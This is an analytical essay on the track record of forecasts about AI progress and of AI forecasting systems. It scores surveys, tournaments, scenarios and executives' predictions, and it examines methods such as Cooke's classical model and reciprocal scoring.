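Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by asking its best forecasters, the "Pros", to answer some of the same questions as AI systems, or "bots", at the same time. It compares the combined forecast of the Pros with that of the best bots. The score is 100 times the average difference in log scores, and a negative number means the bots did worse. The first four results come from *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of Metaculus's analyses, and the last from Metaculus (2026).

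| Tournament | Bots' score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −1.3 means about 1% less. When Good Judgment replied to the institute in July, it could still cite Metaculus's finding that the Pros led by a large margin. The newest result removes most of that support, although it covers only 99 questions. The Pros did better on 64% of them, but the bots' wins tended to be larger. Nine of the ten Pros still individually finished above every bot.

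On 5 September 2026, an AI system won a Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is an open contest with hundreds of entrants, and its questions included the price of oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. AI systems also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat systems from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

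The win is weaker evidence than the comparison with the Pros, because the cup doesn't necessarily attract the best human forecasters. The cup also rewards forecasters for being close to the truth for as long as possible, which probably helps a system that can check the news all day. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes such placings as closer to "exhibition results" than to strict head-to-head competition. Even so, the forecaster now thinks AI systems are close to competing with the best people, after thinking a year earlier that they couldn't.

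These contests also provide better evidence than most earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters. Many of those claims relied on tests with questions that had already resolved, so a system may have learned the answers in training or found them through a search engine that misdated an article. Metaculus distrusts such results until the systems do equally well on live questions.

An accurate AI forecaster would be useful even if it never became more accurate than people. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A government could ask thousands of detailed questions about AI and check the short-term forecasts as the outcomes became known.

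### Conditional, causal and distant questions

Governments and funders mostly want to know what will happen if they act. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written in November 2026, Alexander (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock-market crash is if the Democrats win an election. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to thought that the systems had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters, and the institute was preparing a new test.

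Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can mislead, because the condition is itself a clue about the world. In an invented example, AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Transformative AI by 2036 has a 40% chance if progress is fast and 5% if it is slow. Regulation would halve either chance, but governments regulate 80% of the time when progress is fast and only 20% of the time when it is slow. If we learn that governments have regulated, progress is probably fast, and the chance of transformative AI is

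0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2.5% = 16.5%.

If they haven't, it is

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%.

A forecaster who gave exactly these two numbers would be right, yet a minister might conclude from them that regulation brings transformative AI closer.

To forecast the effect of regulation, forecasters have to hold fixed the speed of progress and anything else that influences both regulation and the outcome. An AI system can work through hundreds of combinations of such factors, which people would find tedious. But the results are hard to score because only one course of events actually happens. The institute is therefore experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game similar to *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to see what difference the decision makes. It isn't clear how well skill in a game would carry over to politics.

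Forecasting skill on long-range questions is also largely untested. ForecastBench includes some questions that look up to ten years ahead, but most of its resolved questions are short-term. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an advantage on questions that span years, though capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

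In the meantime, people can only compare the answers with one another. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked two AI systems for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on the exact wording. All three may have relied on similar evidence and made the same mistake. FutureSearch's answer also depended on a forecast about transformative AI, since its system based the low figure partly on the assumption that transformative AI wouldn't speed up medical research.

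## Scored forecasts of AI progress

The most direct way to judge AI forecasters is to score their AI forecasts that have come due. Researchers, hobby forecasters, superforecasters and company leaders have all made such forecasts since 2016.

### The researchers' milestones, graded twice

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts also asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared AI's progress by 2023 with the years in which the researchers had given each milestone a 50% chance. Of the 11 milestones forecast for 2023 or earlier, AI had reached five within about a year of the forecast date, including the essay exactly on time, and had not reached the other six. It had also reached six of the 21 later milestones early. Alexander was impressed by the forecasts. The researchers' 90%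 ranges had failed only once, because AI still couldn't beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

His count is a little high. One of his tables marks two milestones, transcribing accented speech and building a 3D model from a video, as achieved early, but another marks them as not yet achieved. Without them, only four came early. Some of the later dates also look wrong now. The researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. If those proofs are correct, the forecast was about 40 years too late.

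AI Impacts put the same questions to a mostly new group of researchers in 2022. Nine milestones came earlier than the researchers expected and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range. Some had already happened when the survey was taken. An AI system had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which the researchers had put four to ten years away. The order in which they expected AI to master the tasks correlated only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

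Alexander suspects that respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable rather than estimating a date. In both rounds they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, moderate ones five to ten, and hard ones about fifty. For an event that happened in 2022, an answer of "six years" was accurate in 2016 but wrong in 2022. If all respondents had done this, the forecast dates would have moved six years later between the rounds, but the median moved three. So the success of the first round is weak evidence that AI researchers can forecast AI, because much the same habit failed six years later.

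### Metaculus questions and a contest on benchmarks

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, which offered prize money for accuracy. The questions covered periods from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 had resolved clearly, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the site's combined forecasts on them. On these questions, a forecaster spreads probability over a range of possible values. Metaculus's version of the log score compares that forecast with an even spread over the whole range. A forecast that does as well as the even spread scores zero, and better forecasts score higher.

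The average was 0.701, well below the 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus, and about 30% of the forecasts were no better than chance. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or Metaculus may have asked harder questions about it. Alexander cites a similar result for yes-or-no questions. Metaculus forecasts beat a simple base-rate formula by 0.88 on 56 questions about AI and by 1.25 on all 1,373.

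Prieto found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. The forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of these questions had little to do with AI. The world's top supercomputers, for example, mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers in any six months depends partly on conference deadlines. Still, a forecaster who expected faster progress on every question would have been more accurate on the benchmarks but less accurate on the rest.

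Metaculus had run an earlier series for a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts, who averaged 1.766 on its 11 numerical questions. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to combine forecasting skill with knowledge of AI, although the questions were different and very few.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, ran a forecasting contest on benchmark scores. For June 2022, the forecasters' central estimate on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 12.7%, but the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the best system scored 67.5%. The forecasters were skilled generalists, but specialists don't seem to have expected such fast progress either. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts.

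### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Steinhardt had published these results by the time the XPT forecasters stopped updating their answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute says was on 31 October 2022. The tournament's 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about extinction, as well as short-range questions on AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

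Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
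| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the benchmark figures are the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, an unbiased forecaster would average about 50%, not 100%, since results would beat expectations half the time. By that standard, the experts underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so by much more. But the same improvement in language models probably contributed to all four outcomes, so they are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be.

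Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Part of their advantage on AI may therefore have come from general optimism about technology.

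Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, about the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public were far less accurate, at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

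Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between superforecasters and experts, but the median still didn't beat trend extrapolation. For short-range questions like these, a government would gain more from combining many forecasts than from choosing the right kind of forecaster.

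The institute had also hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on any of the long-term risks.

There could still be a connection, because a real correlation would be hard to detect if luck accounts for most of the differences in measured accuracy. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3 and only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects skill. The expected correlation in the data is then 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, which a sample of 169 people would detect only about half the time. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

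### The Olympiad question under two scoring rules

Both groups did badly on the Olympiad question, but the choice of scoring rule determines how much worse the superforecasters did. Treating each group's figure as one person's forecast gives:

| | Forecast | Squared gap | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | −3.772 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | −2.453 |
| Experts' advantage | | 0.119 | 1.319 |

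To see how large these advantages are, suppose the superforecasters give an event a probability of 80%, the experts give it 70%, and it happens. The superforecasters' advantage on this hypothetical question is 0.3² − 0.2² = 0.05 under the Brier score and ln(0.8/0.7) = 0.134 under the log score. They would need three such questions to outweigh the Olympiad under the Brier score and ten under the log score. With five, they would be ahead under the Brier score but behind under the log score.

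The log score is the better measure here for anyone who cares mostly about surprises. A government that had planned for a 1-in-12 chance would have been better prepared than one that had planned for a 1-in-43 chance, but the two forecasts get nearly the same Brier score.

If AI had not reached gold level, the superforecasters would have done better, but only by 0.007 under the Brier score or 0.067 under the log score. Forecasters who give 2.3% to events that others put at 8.6% will usually score slightly better, but they will score much worse when an event happens. Over many such questions, their average Brier score is better only if fewer than 5.5% of the events happen, and their average log score is better only if fewer than 4.8% do. One event can't show which group was closer to the true frequency.

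### Forecasts made for 2025

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Most of the 421 participants found the survey through the site's newsletter or social media. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior and unusually convinced that AI will soon transform the world. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040.

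| Question | Latest value when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
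| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI considers the benchmark forecasts good, apart from Cybench. That description fit the OSWorld forecast better before Epoch AI corrected the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%. The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this already exceeded the median forecast of earlier respondents. Later respondents guessed somewhat too high, and the two groups' errors offset each other in the overall median.

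Even these enthusiasts expected only about half the actual revenue. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, which included figures from August 2024, when the total by December was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even from the correct starting point, tripling would have produced only $19.2 billion.

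Respondents could also give ranges they were 80% sure contained the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the answer, so people had a reasonable idea of how uncertain they were. For revenue, only 58% did.

Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in three areas. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives those medians a Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. The survey's benchmark questions were easier to forecast. Many respondents had argued correctly that AI wouldn't help experts invent new kinds of threat, but they missed that it could help people with little training.

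People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate on average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.39). The survey covered a narrow range of opinion, since hardly anyone in it expected HLMI after 2040. Still, the result fits with the XPT, which found no link between short-range accuracy and long-range beliefs. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of the company Mechanize disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, largely because they disagree about how much benchmarks matter for it, which next year's scores can't settle.

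Two specialists ranked high among the 421: Ajeya Cotra, who built the Biological Anchors model, came third, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford came 14th. A person picked in advance would have had a 0.7% chance of finishing in the top three by luck. These results are some evidence that people who forecast AI for a living are better than hobbyists at forecasting it a year ahead. They are weak evidence of how accurate Cotra's longer-range forecasts are, such as her 2050 median for transformative AI, which she moved to 2040 two years later.

 

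### LEAP questions that events have overtaken

Most LEAP questions are still open, but AI has already passed some of the panel's forecasts. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early.

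A reader commented below the article that the section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% meant it had solved five. The four leading models before it had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number AI systems had solved. The forecast was still badly wrong, but the test was so small that each problem changed the score by about seven percentage points.

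In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast what METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate would be at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR had published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview, already above the public's median. If the time horizon doubled every seven months from there, it would pass the other two medians in just over five weeks.

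Superforecasters did not predict the slowest progress of any group here, or in LEAP's question about when AI would beat them at forecasting. They may no longer be the group most sceptical about AI, as the XPT found them to be.

### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027* made unusually specific predictions, so the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, can compare it with events. Todd reports the project's estimate that the world has moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which means that something predicted to take 12 months would take 13 to 17. He considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. He adds that it described the course of events its forecasters thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. They therefore expected events to move a little slower than the scenario, roughly as they have.

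Revenue grew faster than predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is less favourable to *AI 2027*. It uses data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their employees' actual work, which is much messier than METR's test tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. Naam says the gap is widening every month. A few months at one company is a short record, and Anthropic has not released comparable data. But the scenario's central claim is that AI will take over AI research, so how well AI does real research matters more to it than revenue does. The scenario has so far done well on easily counted measures,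 but it is too early to say whether it has done well on others.

### What company leaders predicted

Company leaders rarely state probabilities, but some of their claims have dates. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all code. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) quotes him in full. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports two other claims. AI Forecast Ledger, a website without a named author, lists a fourth in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) and grades three of the four.

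| Leader | Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI is more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
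| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI is better than almost all humans at almost all things | End of 2027 | Open |

Amodei's claim about code shows how much a forecast's score can depend on its wording. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to measure it. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated predictions with verdicts, calls the claim "False in the relevant sense" because the number of lines is not a relevant measure. Counted by lines alone, the 90% figure might well be true. John Gruber, who writes the blog Daring Fireball, had saved the prediction for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but decided that Amodei had only put it too simply.

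The website AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September 2026. One, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, came true. The other four failed, including Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. But the site collects "the loudest public predictions about AI", which are unlikely to be typical. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as correct a forecast by the sceptic Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, that no system would solve more than four of a list of challenging tasks by the end of 2025.

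### Did the fastest forecasters show skill?

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, judged in October 2026 that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. In his view, company leaders were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic, and only slightly. He thinks a forecaster would have done pretty well by assuming that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

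Todd and AI Forecast Ledger use different measures, which may be why their results seem to conflict. AI Forecast Ledger records whether something happened by the deadline, so a leader's prediction that comes true three months late counts as a miss. Todd measures how far off the date was, which makes leaders look more accurate. Yes-or-no scoring also understates the errors of forecasters who give low probabilities. A leader who privately gave 90% to a claim that failed would have a squared gap of 0.81. The superforecasters' low probability for the Olympiad result gave them a larger squared gap, 0.955, but a ledger of bold claims would not record it as a miss.

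Todd admits his own errors. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it reached 94% in September 2026. He allowed more than five years for something that took about 13 months, so he was too slow by a factor of about five. Leaders who predict six months for something that takes 18 are too fast by a factor of three. His ranking is plausible on that comparison, though it leaves out claims such as Musk's, which missed their deadlines and still have not come true.

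His evidence against the other groups is weaker than it looks because he collected it in October 2026, and several of his examples are forecasts for the end of 2026 or for 2030. Such a forecast could already have proved too low by then, but nobody could yet show that it was too high. A list of forecasts already proved wrong will therefore consist almost entirely of underestimates, even if half of all forecasts turn out to be overestimates.

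Todd's revenue example shows the problem. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had already passed $100 billion by July. Todd forecast $225 billion. If both forecasts cover the same companies, Todd's will be closer only if revenue exceeds $157.5 billion by December. He acknowledges that his figure may be too high, but so far only the superforecasters' figure can be counted as a miss.

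In another of his examples, most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. This example has a different weakness, because some of the error may come from the 2% starting figure LEAP gave its panellists, which was probably too low.

The exercises with fixed deadlines avoid the problem of timing, and they support Todd on benchmarks. Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest, the XPT and the Metaculus tournament all expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did. The AI Digest's respondents, who expected fast progress, came much closer. In the XPT, superforecasters were further off than domain experts. There is no comparable exercise for company leaders.

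It is also unclear whether the leaders' success shows skill. Suppose that a skilled forecaster judges correctly 80% of the time whether the next two years will be fast or slow, while an enthusiast always says "fast". In a fast period, the skilled forecaster has an 80% chance of being right and the enthusiast is certain to be, so a correct "fast" multiplies the odds that the speaker is skilled by 0.8. Someone who thought the two equally likely should lower the chance of skill from 50% to 44%. Only a slow period could distinguish the skilled forecaster from the enthusiast. A correct "fast" does count against the speaker being someone who always says "slow", so the leaders have earned more credit than people who insisted that AI was stalling.

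AI progress has had slow periods, though the field had different leaders then. Herbert Simon and I. J. Good were about as close to the research of their day as Amodei is now. Their forecasts in the 1950s and 1960s were just as confident, and they were wrong by decades. The pattern was reversed for the surveyed researchers, whose guesses stayed roughly the same, fitting the years after 2016 but failing after 2022.

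A forecaster could also show skill during a period of fast progress by predicting which things will move fast and which won't. Todd has some claim to this skill, because he expected rapid progress in AI but wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on as normal. Most other forecasters expected the same of the economy, so this wasn't a bold prediction. The leaders' record is poorer here. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people in the industry were clearly right that AI would improve very fast, but that the growth, job losses and radical changes to daily life they predicted have yet to appear. Altman's claim about agents in the workforce concerned these effects.

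Leaders also influence what they predict. Amodei can tell his engineers to use AI, and OpenAI can decide to train its models for mathematics competitions. This influence may make their near-term forecasts about their own products more accurate than anyone else's, but it doesn't make them better at forecasting how quickly hospitals or law firms will change.

Todd's account of his own mistakes may be more useful than his ranking. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he put many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible hedge, but those forecasts were too slow because the new trend held. He also thought of benchmark scores in percentage points rather than proportions, so he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as small, although it doubles the score just as a rise from 10% to 20% does. He says he had corrected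 both mistakes by the end of 2025 and his forecasts have been more accurate since. If so, he improved through feedback on short-range questions, which is how Kahneman and Klein think people acquire skill.

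## Testing forecasters before the outcome is known

Benjamin Todd improved by getting feedback on short-range questions, but the XPT found no link between people's short-range accuracy and their long-range views. Anyone who has to decide now whom to believe about 2045 needs another test. Researchers have tried asking forecasters questions whose answers the organiser already knows, scoring them on how well they predict one another, and looking for near-term events that would change their minds. Forecasters can also bet money or publish detailed predictions with dates.

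### Questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the "classical model" of expert judgement, which governments and researchers have used to study nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. Experts answer the questions being studied along with "seed questions" from the same field, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Experts who do well on the seed questions get more weight on the others.

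Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, set out the formulas. The three numbers create four bins. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Let p be these expected shares, s the actual shares and M the number of seed questions. The calibration score starts from

r = 2M × the sum over the four bins of s × ln(s/p),

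which is zero if the actual shares match the expected ones and grows as they diverge. The score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get an r at least this large by luck, so higher is better.

Take two invented experts, Carla and Dev, who answer ten seed questions.

| Where the true value fell | Expected | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% number | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
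| Between the 5% and 50% numbers | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Between the 50% and 95% numbers | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% number | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| r | | 0.89 | 10.62 |
| Calibration score | | 0.83 | 0.014 |

Carla's r, for example, is 20 × (2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)) = 0.89. Her score of 0.83 is the highest possible with ten questions, because a perfect match would require 0.5 or 4.5 true values in each interval. Dev's ranges should have contained about nine of the true values but contained only five. Fewer than one perfectly calibrated expert in 500 would miss that often.

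Small differences in the score mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same ranges, but one expert's 50% number was exactly right on four questions. The formula counts an exact match as falling below the 50% number, so the counts of true values in this expert's four intervals were 1, 6, 2 and 1, and the score was 0.39 instead of 0.83. Hanea and Nane therefore suggest treating any score above a threshold, often 0.05, as good calibration.

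Someone could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the model also measures how informative the answers are. On a question about a percentage, an expert who answers 5, 15 and 25 gets an information score of 1.21, while one who answers 30, 50 and 70 gets 0.55. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. If Carla averages 0.55 for information and Dev 1.21, their products are 0.46 and 0.017. Carla gets 96% of the weight because Dev's narrow ranges so often missed the true value.

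### Does weighting the experts help?

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) analysed 49 studies with 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05. To test performance weights, Cooke and colleagues calculated them from 80% of each study's seed questions and applied them to the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies because they gave narrower ranges. Their average calibration score was slightly lower (0.43 against 0.54).

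Cooke and colleagues also report that performance weighting brought central estimates 65% closer to the truth than a simple average of the experts' central estimates. This overstates the benefit, because the simple average's typical error was 1.65 times as large, which means weighting made the error 39% smaller. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights made it 32% smaller, and performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%. Most of the gain therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them properly. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. Their central estimates averaged 533, but both ways of combining the ranges gave a figure close to the true number, 200.

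Critics have asked whether the experts differ in skill or some were just lucky or less tired. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration beat 95% of the shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if the differences were luck.

An expert's weight can still be unstable. In a study of ice sheets, seven experts' weights ranged from zero to full weight, depending on which 13 of the 16 seed questions Cooke and colleagues used to calculate them. Other researchers have run their own tests. For instance, Lin and Cheng (2009) left out one seed question at a time in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that early tests gave uneven results. The largest favourable test comes from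 the method's inventor, and it covers only seed questions because the answers to the questions that prompted the studies are mostly still unknown.

This is a serious limitation for AI. According to Hanea and Nane, the best seed questions are predictions about the same subject that resolve soon after the experts answer. An organiser could ask for METR's next time horizon or an AI company's revenue next quarter, but these are at best related to the question of when transformative AI will arrive. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one type of task carries over to another. An expert who earned a high weight would have shown that they can give honest and reasonably narrow ranges for measurable quantities. That skill would have helped with estimating an input to Cotra's model, such as the price of computing, but much less with choosing between her six anchors.

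An organiser could favour one profession by choosing seed questions it knows well. Experts could look up answers that are already public, so a facilitator needs to watch them. The formula can also reward uninformative answers. Suppose all ten true values are percentages that obviously lie between 10 and 90. Anyone who answers 10, 90 and 91 is sure to hit the second bin, and anyone who answers 9, 10 and 90 is sure to hit the third. Four answers of each kind, plus one range deliberately too high (90, 91 and 92) and one too low (8, 9 and 10), produce hits of 1, 4, 4 and 1. The average information score is about 1.76, because the formula counts the tiny gap between 90 and 91 as precision. These answers match Carla's calibration score and far exceed her information score of 0.55. An analyst who read them would notice, but a subtler version would be harder to catch.

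### Predicting other forecasters

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a method for questions that nobody can resolve in time. The organiser divides forecasters with good records into separate teams and rewards each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. This gives forecasters a reason to try to be accurate if they expect the other team to do so.

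Karger and colleagues randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups and asked them to forecast ten quantities less than four weeks ahead, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The first group could win prizes for being close to the outcomes, the second for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third by random draw. Their median standardised errors (lower is better) were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, so people who tried to match the superforecasters were about as accurate as people who tried to match the outcomes. The superforecaster-matching group did slightly worse than the outcome-matching group (−0.51 against −0.61) on a second measure, which also scored the ranges people gave.

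The experiment shows that the method can motivate people to make an effort. The superforecasters they tried to match were good at forecasting a few weeks ahead, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works for distant events.

Karger and colleagues also discuss how the method can fail. Suppose three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Once each expects the others to give a particular answer, nobody gains by giving a different one. The lazy answers stop winning if everyone knows that at least one person always does the serious modelling, provided that everyone who does it reaches the same answer, but careful people who study transformative AI reach very different answers.

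The method also discourages dissent. Someone who gives transformative AI a 40% chance by 2036, but expects the other team's median to be 10%, will expect to score best by answering 10%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records are unlikely to share a bias. But superforecasters as a group underestimated AI progress in the XPT, so a forecaster who correctly expected faster progress would have scored badly for saying so.

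Private information causes a similar problem. If each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, so a forecaster can safely use the article. But if each member has a 0.1% chance of learning a secret inside an AI company, the team will miss it 95% of the time, so an employee who knew the secret would do better to ignore it.

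Forecasters could cheat by agreeing on answers with a friend on the other team, although organisers can make this harder by keeping team membership secret. A good reciprocal score would show that someone understands what respected forecasters think and has probably done some work, but not whether those forecasters are right. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) suggests using similar scores for other things that are hard to measure, such as how insightful an explanation is.

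### What a panel will say in 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute used a related method in LEAP. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI capabilities by the end of 2030, and asked participants to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match at that point. The institute will be able to score these predictions against the panel's vote, even if people still disagree about which scenario came true. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

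titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* timelines model, pointed out that the institute had mixed up three questions. The last column shows how someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance might answer each of them.

| Question | Where it appeared | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | The report's main text | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | A footnote, as titotal read it | 36% |
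| What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? | The survey | 35% |

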